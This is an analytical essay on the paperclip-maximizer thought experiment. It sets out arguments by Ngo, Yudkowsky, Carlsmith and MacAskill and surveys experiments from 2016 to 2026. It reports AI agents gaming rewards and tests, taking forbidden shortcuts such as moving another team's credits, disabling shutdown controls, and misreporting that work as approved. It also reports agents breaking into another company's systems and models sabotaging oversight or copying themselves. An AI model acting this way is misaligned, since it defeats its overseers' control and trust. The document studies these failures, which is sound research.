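Because no cell's score depends on its neighbours, the machine can find the contents that give a single cell the highest score and copy them into every cell. The smaller the cells, the smaller the thing it copies. Most human values don't work like this. A second performance of the same concert on the same evening is worth less than the first, so a person planning the evening can't score each hour separately.

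The other property is a broad scope. A machine that wants as many squiggles as possible in one room would soon run out of uses for more resources. But "room" is a human concept with many awkward cases, such as doorways and cupboards, and defining it precisely would complicate the goal. Ngo suggested that "in our lightcone", meaning everywhere a signal sent from here could ever reach, is a simpler limit because physics defines it exactly. In an earlier draft he had used goals with no limit. The researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that a utility function with no upper bound violates standard conditions of rationality, which suggests that such goals are less simple than they look.

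The last claim is that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will move towards these simplest ones. An AI that makes squiggles instead of doing its job gets a low reward in training. But an AI that understands it is in training may do its job to gain people's trust, so that it can make squiggles later. Almost any broad goal would lead it to behave well for the time being, so the rewards would no longer keep its goal from changing. Ngo argued that regularization, a pressure towards simplicity that engineers commonly build into training, would then push the goal towards squiggles. An AI that began with good goals could lose them without any visible change in its behaviour.

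Ngo compared this with what happens to some moral philosophers. Utilitarians, who want to maximize welfare, disagree about what welfare is. Some list many goods, such as friendship and knowledge. Others count only the satisfaction of preferences. Hedonists count only pleasure, which is simpler still and leaves out much of what people care about. The most extreme hedonists want to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If scientists found the smallest brain circuit that feels pleasure, Ngo wrote, these hedonists would in effect be squiggle maximizers. He found it somewhat worrying that more intelligent people tend to be more sympathetic to their view.

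Commenters pointed out that this is weak evidence. Hedonistic utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, and the differences in intelligence between humans are small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Most hedonistic utilitarians also still raise families and listen to complicated music. Ngo granted that they are not fully committed to hedonium, but he found it striking that they care about it at all.

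### Objections to Ngo's argument

Ngo raised three objections himself in a follow-up post. The first was that compressed knowledge can be slow to use. In theory, the laws of particle physics determine all of chemistry, but a chemist who had to derive every reaction from them would never finish. Intelligent minds therefore keep many facts ready to use alongside the laws. His example was a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution. She still remembers what she knew about the park's animals, but she can now organize it better and make better guesses about a species that has just moved in. Ngo therefore weakened his claim about compression, saying instead that intelligence makes knowledge more *systematic*, with simple principles at the top from which the rest would follow.

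Ngo was not persuaded by the argument that an AI might compress only its beliefs because, unlike goals, they have to match reality. He thought that beliefs and goals are hard to separate, because wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. A machine with many conflicting goals would also struggle to act coherently, and one that pursued them hard would keep running into cases its concepts didn't cover. Finding principles to settle those cases would make its goals more systematic too.

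The objection Ngo found most compelling was that AIs would themselves resist the change. An AI that cares about something now has a reason to keep caring about it, and may give up some intelligence to do so. This is why a paperclip maximizer would refuse a new goal, but it also makes it harder for an AI with a different goal to become one. Ngo noted that the objection holds however intelligent the AI becomes, but that it counts mainly against squiggles and does much less to rule out other bad goals, since an AI that starts with one of those would protect it in the same way.

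Commenters disputed the step from simple representations to simple goals. One imagined an unintelligent AI that has to pick a number from 1 to 10 and whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When the AI becomes more intelligent, it grasps the idea of evenness and restates its goal as "an even number". The description is shorter, but the same five numbers satisfy it. In the commenter's view, Ngo had shown only that a more intelligent mind can describe its goal more briefly. A superintelligence could likewise describe a complex human ideal briefly without changing the ideal.

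Ngo replied that some goals don't survive a better understanding of the world. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, they could keep that goal only by defining it in terms of an imaginary world with different physics, which would be very complicated. It is more natural to switch to a related goal, such as going into space, reaching the poles or exploring more broadly. Other discoveries change a goal less. People once thought air was a basic substance, but now know that it is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, plus small amounts of other gases. A goal about air must then either specify how far the mixture may vary or become a goal about gases in general.

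This is a good answer to the claim that goals always carry over unchanged, but it doesn't show that they would turn into squiggles. The flat-earther who takes up space travel has a simple new goal that other people can still recognize and share. Ngo would need a further reason to think that a long series of such changes ends in something worthless.

Other commenters doubted that goals get simpler with intelligence. A dog has more complicated goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a human has more complicated goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. A more intelligent mind may store each goal more compactly, but it also has new things to want. Another commenter challenged the idea that compression leads to small things. In networks that recognize images, the later layers hold the most compressed information, such as whether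 the picture contains a dog, which depends on large parts of the image.

Ngo had called his reasoning about simple goals "inherently very vague and speculative", and the objections support that description. The argument explains how a trained mind might end up wanting one tiny thing everywhere, but it gives little reason to think this likely.

### Yudkowsky's odds

On a different point, Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that the size and simplicity of the squiggles were not important, and that a misaligned machine might build giant mechanical clocks instead. He was concerned that the result would have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective", meaning one that would welcome minds and pleasures very unlike our own.

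He then amended this slightly. He still thought that guessing the objects would be small was better than guessing at random, because a machine whose goal awards a point for each thing of a certain kind gets more points by making them tiny. People similarly prefer to buy a cookie for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, so that they have resources left for more fun. But he wrote that nothing else in his argument depends on size, since squiggles of nickel as large as a solar system would be just as worthless.

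Ngo asked Yudkowsky for a rough estimate of how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to mainly value tiny squiggles rather than have some other bad goal. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day, and guessed odds of 1 to 3, or a one in four chance. He thought this was probably correct to within one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and it has to apply to the odds here, since multiplying a probability of one in four by ten would give more than 100%. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*), so the range works out like this:

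| If the guess is | Odds of tiny squiggles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Too high by two orders of magnitude | 1 to 300 | 0.3% |
| Too high by one | 1 to 30 | 3% |
| Right | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Too low by one | 10 to 3 | 77% |
| Too low by two | 100 to 3 | 97% |

The full range runs from about 0.3% to about 97%, which is close to saying that he didn't know. The figures are also conditional on a superintelligence already being out of control, and don't measure how likely that is.

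In 2018 he described the original idea in terms of tiny molecular structures, and LessWrong later named its entry after these "squiggles". His middle guess in 2024 was that three out of four runaway superintelligences would spend most of their resources on something else. So "squiggle" describes the general case no better than "paperclip" does, unless readers take both words to mean any worthless result.

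Yudkowsky also told Ngo that it wouldn't shock him if such machines ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network a little at a time to improve its score, might create preferences much faster than natural selection did. Some of those preferences might survive when the machine thought over what it wanted, though he considered this much less likely. Or a lot of random detail might get into the machine's first attempt to sort out its own goals and stay there. Ngo's argument depends on goals becoming simple, so it can't be why Yudkowsky expects worthless ones.

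### From slightly wrong to worthless

His reason has more to do with how easily value is lost. He thinks that dropping just one of the many values that make up a good future could leave almost nothing worth having. If people lost the capacity for boredom, for example, they might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, examined this idea in a series of essays. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he looked for a formal argument behind it. The closest he found was extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law about what happens when somebody uses enormous power to pursue a flawed measure.

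Suppose that the true value of any ordinary situation lies between 0 and 100, and that an AI's slightly wrong measure of it is never off by more than 1. If the AI picks the situation that scores highest by its measure, the true value of its choice is at most 2 points below the best available. Now suppose the AI becomes powerful enough to create situations that nobody has ever seen. True value there lies between 0 and 1,000, but in a few strange cases the measure overstates it by a million. The AI will choose one of those cases, because no true value could make up the difference. The high score is no evidence that the case is actually valuable, and most arrangements of matter are worth nothing to anyone. Carlsmith wrote that in this situation the AI would push the universe in a direction that is effectively random by human standards, and he called this the generalized meaning of "paperclips".

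In this sense, "paperclips" means whatever a powerful agent produces when its values are a little off. The word no longer has any connection with manufacturing or molecules, and the flawed values could come either from training or from an engineer who wrote down the wrong goal.

Carlsmith didn't think the argument was airtight, because someone still had to show when and why a slightly wrong measure goes badly wrong at the extremes. He cited Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, who had pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human life, such as boredom, consciousness or all contact with reality. Getting every component slightly wrong might be much less harmful.

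Carlsmith's main doubt came from applying the argument to people, whose values also differ. Some of his friends would be happy with an eternity of perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky would regard as the loss of nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering and might prefer an empty universe. The two groups agree about most everyday questions but would pursue opposite futures if they had unlimited power. If any small difference in values is fatal, most people are paperclip maximizers to one another, and someone whose outlook changes slightly after reading a book becomes one to their earlier self.

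He didn't accept that conclusion, and thought that a great many people given such power would create something far better than paperclips. So either the argument needs qualifying, or humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. He called the second possibility a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. He suggested that the trouble comes largely from imagining one agent with unlimited power over the future. Laws, rivals and other checks have helped prevent anyone from gaining such power, so people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with it. Having many AIs wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a world shared by staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers might still have no room for people.

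In informal notes on the same subject, Carlsmith listed assumptions that the image of the paperclip machine brings into the argument. The machine's utility grows in proportion to its resources, it cares about the distant future as much as the present, and it wants copies of a single thing. An AI might lack some of these features. If a small amount of matter gave it 99% of what it wanted, for instance, it would have much less to gain from seizing the galaxies. He also proposed a more realistic case, in which an AI tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is far less obvious how much power this AI would need before its behaviour became disastrous.

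In a companion essay, Carlsmith separated the fear that AIs will kill everyone from the fear that their values will shape a future with nothing of worth in it, two fears that the paperclip story combines. He imagined people who love paperclips, obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly, and spend their own money on filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may find this odd, but a liberal society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. Conversely, a perfect utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure.

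If training left an AI with a worthless idea of what to do with spare matter, but also with a strong aversion to killing people and taking their property, the AI would be closer to the paperclip collectors than to the paperclip maximizer. For the story to end as it does, training has to get both the goal and the aversion wrong, or the AI has to find a way around its aversion.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

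Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stated the training reading most publicly in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. In this thesis, the danger comes from how the superintelligence is built, regardless of what its builders ask for.

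Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, set out the book's core argument in steps:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a complicated tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour during training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants.
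4. So if people build superintelligence by anything like current methods, it will take over and leave a basically worthless world.

In this argument, nobody chooses the AI's drives, and people can't tell what they are from its good behaviour. The AI isn't obeying an order too literally, and the argument doesn't depend on paperclips or any other particular product. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection. Unlike the usual maximizer, the AI has many goals instead of one. This is nearly the reverse of Ngo's route to a worthless future, in which the goal becomes ever simpler.

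The machine in the original story wants only paperclips and can always use more matter, but an AI with a hundred modest desires might be content once it had satisfied them. In the fifth chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that among many complicated preferences at least one is likely to be open-ended, and that one is enough to make the AI want a little more matter and energy. If, for example, each drive had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one of 50 drives was open-ended would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With three drives it would be only about 14%. The answer therefore depends on the AI having many drives, and Carlsmith thought that the book gave no strong argument for this.

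Carlsmith also objected that wanting more is different from trying to take over the world. An AI might have one open-ended desire but also a strong reluctance to harm people, or a fear of what would happen if it tried and failed. The one desire would be enough to make it attempt a takeover only if doing so had almost no downside for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a machine powerful enough to be in that position. Carlsmith was more interested in the less powerful AIs that would come before it, which people could use to help make later ones safe.

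Much of Carlsmith's essay concerns how strange the drives would be. Developers first train current AI models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models learn what people mean by honesty or helpfulness before anyone starts rewarding them for it. Natural selection could not make early humans care about genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith acknowledged that a machine can understand a concept without caring about it, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does. But he thought that learning a concept early makes it more likely to shape what the AI wants. He also complained that people who worry about AI often count a model's bad behaviour as evidence for their view without counting its good behaviour as evidence against it.

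Carlsmith still found it quite plausible that AIs have alien motivations and will continue to. His main reply was that this might not matter as much as the book suggests. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI whose long-term goals are even slightly wrong would create a roughly worthless world if it optimized hard enough, but he denied that anyone needs to build an AI with long-term goals. Developers could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, and that bases this refusal on the action itself rather than on the future it wants.

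An AI like that can have slightly strange values and remain safe. Carlsmith imagined one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference could be fatal if the AI uses schmonesty to design the whole future. But to stop the AI from lying its way into power, schmonesty only has to match honesty in the situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, programs that recognize cats make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they are still good enough for most uses.

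Carlsmith himself acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than a cat detector. He also took seriously the worry that an AI pursuing some long-term task would find a harmful plan that its scruples did not cover. For example, a rule against lying is little help if there are many ways to take over without lying. He called it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power, though he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, and said that he was speaking only for himself.

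### Counting goals

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to an earlier step in the argument. In his review of the book, he described the classic case for catastrophe as two claims, that good goals are a tiny part of the space of possible goals and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. He objected that what *most* goals are like is weak evidence about which goals are *likely*, if "most" even makes sense here. Most of the directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that is very weak evidence about his chances of hitting it when he aims.

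A numerical example illustrates his point. Suppose there are 1,000 possible bad goals and one good one. If training were equally likely to produce any of these goals, the chance of getting the good one would be about 0.1%. But if training is 2,000 times as likely to produce the good goal as any particular bad one, the chance is 2,000 out of 3,000, or about 67%. The number of bad goals matters only in combination with how likely training is to produce each goal, and people who only count goals leave out that likelihood.

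Yudkowsky's argument about camouflaged tanks had the same gap. He counted the concepts that fit the photographs, but image classifiers often learn roughly the right one. Carlsmith thought that much of the book's worry about machine learning came down to the complaint that too many functions fit the data. He thought this couldn't be the whole story, because trained systems so often cope well with new cases. Another critic of the counting argument explained their success by saying that training, to a first approximation, finds the simplest function that fits the examples, because a network can represent a simple function in many more ways than a complicated one.

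A writer on LessWrong replied that MacAskill was aiming a musket at a target somewhere beyond the Moon, and that one could safely predict he would miss. The writer saw two ways to align an AI with human values. Engineers could write the values down exactly, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years, or they could make the AI want to work out human values for itself, as Yudkowsky had proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The second way requires a training target that reliably produces this wish, and according to the writer no company has one. The writer argued that rewarding an AI for imitating human behaviour wouldn't work, because that behaviour comes from conflicting drives, which the AI would have to sort out instead of copying.

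The writer added that competence is easier to train than goodness, because any process that rewards solving problems makes a system better at solving problems in general, while nothing comparable pulls it towards kindness or humour. A company that put equal effort into both would therefore make faster progress on competence.

This reply is better than the counting argument because it considers what the people training the AI can do. Its weakness is that it assumes they must hit one particular target. The writer invited readers to suggest a third way, and Carlsmith's instruction-following AI is an obvious candidate, since it needs neither a complete statement of human values nor a wish to discover them. How hard the target is to hit depends on whether an AI must want exactly the right future, as it would if it were going to run everything, or only has to refuse to take over.

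Both sides of the dispute appeal to simplicity. Critics of the counting argument expect a preference for simple functions to lead training to the intended behaviour, while Ngo expected a preference for simple goals to lead it to squiggles. Both could be right about different stages of training. While an AI's behaviour still depends on its goal, the rewards rule out simple goals that produce bad behaviour, including squiggles. If the AI has started behaving well only to win people's trust, every goal fits the rewards equally well, and a preference for simplicity can lead to any of them. Carlsmith's comparison with cat detectors explicitly excludes AIs that scheme in this way, and he treated preventing such scheming as a separate problem that developers have to solve first. Ngo's argument depends on the AI learning to pretend while its goal can still change.

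## What trained models have shown about each reading, 2016 to 2026

Carlsmith, Ngo and MacAskill argued about machines that nobody has built. Meanwhile, engineers have trained many weaker systems that pursued the wrong goals, and often someone could work out why. These cases can't settle what goals a superintelligence would have, but they show how goals go wrong in practice, and most resemble one reading of the paperclip story more than the other.

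### A boat and a coin

The best-known case of a badly chosen reward comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company's researchers assumed that a high score would mean the agent had raced well, and trained it to maximize its score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

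The boat resembles the machine in the instruction reading, although its goal was given as a score instead of a sentence. Google DeepMind (2020) later pointed out that rewarding the targets had made circling the best possible strategy. The agent had therefore learned correctly, and a more capable one would have circled too. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

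In another game, CoinRun, the reward was sound. The player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

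They set similar traps in other games:

| Game | What earned the reward in training | What the agent did when the levels changed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin, always at the right-hand end | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese, always in the upper right corner | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with shapes | A yellow diagonal line | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
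| Keys and chests | Opening chests, when keys were scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The agent's key collecting resembles the problem behind a question about subgoals and supergoals that people asked Yudkowsky in 2001. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent gathered more than it could ever use and opened chests later than it could have. Yudkowsky's reassuring answer assumed that designers would write down which goals served which, and nobody had done that for this agent.

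All four cases fit the training reading because they show that a sound reward can leave an agent with a goal that nobody intended. The reading also claims that this goal will be worthless or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "randomly-rolled", and the cases don't support that. Going right led to the coin in every training level, so the learned goal was closely related to the intended one.

Even in a game this simple, it is easy to misjudge an agent's goal from how often it gets the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, and the extra 3.63 points may only reflect some skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

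Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew that the coin's position was misleading the agent. Engineers often won't know when an agent is being misled, as Yudkowsky had pointed out with his example of the molecular smiling faces.

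### Cheating on tests

Language models have since supplied most of the evidence, much of it about *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The circling boat is an early example. MIRI, Yudkowsky's old institute, surveys more recent ones in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). AI agents often write programs that return the answers a test expects, or tamper with the test. They reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes cheat after mentioning an instruction not to. MIRI has argued for many years that advanced AI is dangerous, so it isn't a neutral party, but its survey relies partly on reports from Anthropic and from METR, an organization that tests AI systems.

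*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studies models that are trained to follow a written rule and then rewarded for breaking it. The researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, a language model that OpenAI had released for others to build on, to follow a "constitution" of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained these copies on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. To measure the effect, they used other tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheat could pass them.

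On one set of these tasks, the original model cheated 3% of the time before the second round of training and 38% afterwards. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following it during the second round did not reduce the cheating, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats than of the original model's. But these models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks, which looked nothing like the programming tasks.

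The order was clear and the researchers had trained the models to follow it, but the models still learned to break it when they were rewarded for that. Better wording would therefore not have helped, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people overrate what they can achieve by telling a machine what to do. But the models learned exactly the behaviour that the researchers rewarded, as the boat did, so this was an outer failure, with the fault in the reward.

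Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Betley and others reported it in 2025, and MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic later found it in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop reward hacking from making a model more broadly misaligned. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One retells the story of the 2016 boat under the title "When We Learned to Love the Hack". The model then practised on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. The model still became more broadly misaligned.

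The two readings overlap in these experiments. The cheating comes from a badly designed reward, but the wider misbehaviour emerged during training even though nobody rewarded it. That misbehaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of one goal, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and a model might answer one question badly and another well. They could also partly predict which answers would be bad from the model's internal activity before the narrow training began. If that result holds up, a model's behaviour after narrow training depends a good deal on what the model was like before it.

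### Taking shortcuts at work

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether language models trained by reinforcement learning were more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as keeping themselves running. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko rated that test's realism as medium and its scope as narrow, and designed a more realistic one.

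AI agents were given seven office-like jobs on a computer. In one, a company's cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out. The agent can follow the official procedure, which is to reduce the service's use of resources and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the agent can disable the controls that are about to shut down its machine, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it in the files and tools.

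Each job came in eight versions. Ten models tried every version of every job three times, which makes 1,680 runs. The researchers didn't rely on what the agents wrote about their work. A program checked what had happened on the computer, such as whether the credits had moved. It recorded 84 shortcuts, and the researchers added two after reading the logs, for a rate of 5.1%. The counts below follow from that total and from the differences between versions that they report:

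| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Basic: rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Basic, but somebody is monitoring the agent | 6 |
| Basic, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Basic, but success is critical | 4 |
| Basic, but success is critical and existential | 3 |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route doesn't work | 37 |

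Telling the agents that a job was critical made no difference, but leaving them no honest way to finish it raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. The agents also took shortcuts far more often when these were useful, even when the rules allowed them in both cases. This is some evidence that the agents took shortcuts because the shortcuts helped with the job, as one would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis.

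Two of Google's Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one job, a budget was 500 credits short and the official route failed. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

A machine that cared only about finishing the job would have taken the shortcut every time the official route failed. These agents did so in fewer than 18% of such runs. In some of the other runs, the agent may have lacked the skill, because that version of the job also tests whether an agent can get round the obstacle. But Thorstad's distinction still applies, because taking the shortcut would often have raised an agent's chances of success, and the agents usually did not take it.

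The shortcuts were also easy to discourage. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route failed. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an official way to report that they were stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. In most of the original cases, the agent had already opened a document that stated the rules. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't change its plans because somebody repeated a rule it already knew, unless the reminder made it think it was more likely to get caught.

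The agents did not reliably report what they had done. One described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". Another modified the shutdown controls, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, or an agent's written reasoning as a reliable account of its motives. They point to earlier tests in which models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Later analysis suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of that behaviour.

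They found no sign that the agents were planning strategically against their users, and they say their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is about final goals, and nobody knows what these models' final goals are, if they have any.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an unrelated AI company. Within days, Miessler (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, called the break-in an actual instance of the thought experiment, meaning the version in which the AI obeys an instruction too literally.

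Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten. He listed mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual restraints. He also answered people who said the AI was only doing what it was told. The paperclip machine also did what it was told, he wrote, and "that's how misalignment was always going to work".

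According to Alexander, the story had been a "whipping boy" among AI safety researchers for about five years. Some critics thought language models had made it obsolete. They argued that a language model has no goals and only predicts the next word, so it imitates people, and if its developers have it imitate a nice person, it will be nice. Alexander, following the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that this was temporary. Companies want agents that can complete long tasks, so they also train models on programming, hacking and games. He expected this training to give models goals based on success: to finish the task in front of them, to repeat the kinds of action that had worked before, and to gain abilities that would help them succeed in general.

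Alexander tells the paperclip story as one about an instruction, but his explanation of the incident is mostly about training. OpenAI didn't ask its agents to break into another company, and a better-worded question might not have stopped them if training had already made them too eager to succeed. But the goal he describes isn't worthless or strange, because OpenAI did want the agents to succeed at their tasks, though not by whatever means were available. The incident therefore falls between the readings, much like the example of the well-meaning programmers in Bostrom's 2003 essay.

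*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry that Greenblatt carried out at OpenAI with two METR staff members. It reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked throughout the test, then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu drew a different lesson from such incidents. He saw no compelling evidence that AI models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. In his view, companies produce a "distorted intelligence" that cheats and flatters because they train models relentlessly on imperfect measures, such as users' approval or the number of tasks completed. He recommended simpler measures and narrower uses.

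Acemoglu and Alexander largely agree about what went wrong, since both blame training that rewards narrowly defined success. They disagree about whether the problem will grow as systems become more capable. Acemoglu's remedy of narrow systems may not be enough, because Bostrom's factory AI also had a narrow job and one simple measure of success. The remedy would work if narrow systems lacked the general ability to do much harm, but Bostrom's story assumes that its AI has that ability.

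### Whether today's models have final goals

An agent that tries to trick its scorer may want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification so that it can protect another aim. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. The definition deliberately covers both motives. Models with either motive would look alike in training, for the same reason that a paperclip maximizer waiting for its chance to act would look like a helpful machine.

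Many experiments don't address the question because researchers assign the model a goal. In some of these, models have sabotaged oversight or tried to copy themselves to another computer to preserve the assigned goal. On the instruction reading, this resembles the paperclip machine refusing a new goal. But because the goal came from the researcher, the result is weak evidence of what the model would want without it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) adds that the rates in such tests measure how often models choose the harmful option but don't explain why they choose it.

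Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the matter through the models' mistakes. They asked whether a model that fails does so consistently, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically, like somebody in a muddle. To tell the difference, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call *error-incoherence*. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10, and that three models each answer it many times (the numbers are invented):

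| Model's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 11 half the time, 15 half the time | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 behaves like a paperclip maximizer, because it is wrong in the same way every time. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 makes errors of the same size but in no consistent direction.

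Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

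They also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

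This is the most direct experimental argument against the paperclip story, and it mainly concerns the training reading. But the tests mostly used questions with a right answer, and someone can guess erratically at hard physics problems while wanting the same thing all their life. The main commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

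Hägele and colleagues made another concession that bears on the instruction reading. They believed that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed reward, but they worried that where the reward is flawed, the flaw would come to account for most of the error as models improve, because a better model follows its training more faithfully. In that case, the boat example would be a better guide to future errors than the coin example.

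Developers also look for hidden goals. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals and no clear case of deceptive or surprising actions unrelated to the task. The model did cheat on 37.5% of a set of impossible programming problems, a rate that fell to 20% when it was told not to. These are second-hand notes on a company's report about its own product, so they deserve only moderate weight.

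None of these experiments or incidents shows a model with a single, stable, arbitrary final goal. The goals researchers have identified are usually ones that somebody rewarded, or similar ones, and they change with the task, the prompt and the wording of the rules. The experiments can't rule out a hidden goal, because a model that hid its goal well enough would pass the same tests, but so far nobody has needed to assume one to explain the results.

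Alexander mentions the closest parallel to the paperclips in this record in a footnote. For a time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 while answering about 5% of unrelated questions, apparently because training had rewarded it for using the calculator. Nobody had asked for these sums or had any use for them, which is what the training reading predicts. But a machine that valued sums the way the paperclip maximizer values paperclips would have had no reason to limit them to 5% of questions.
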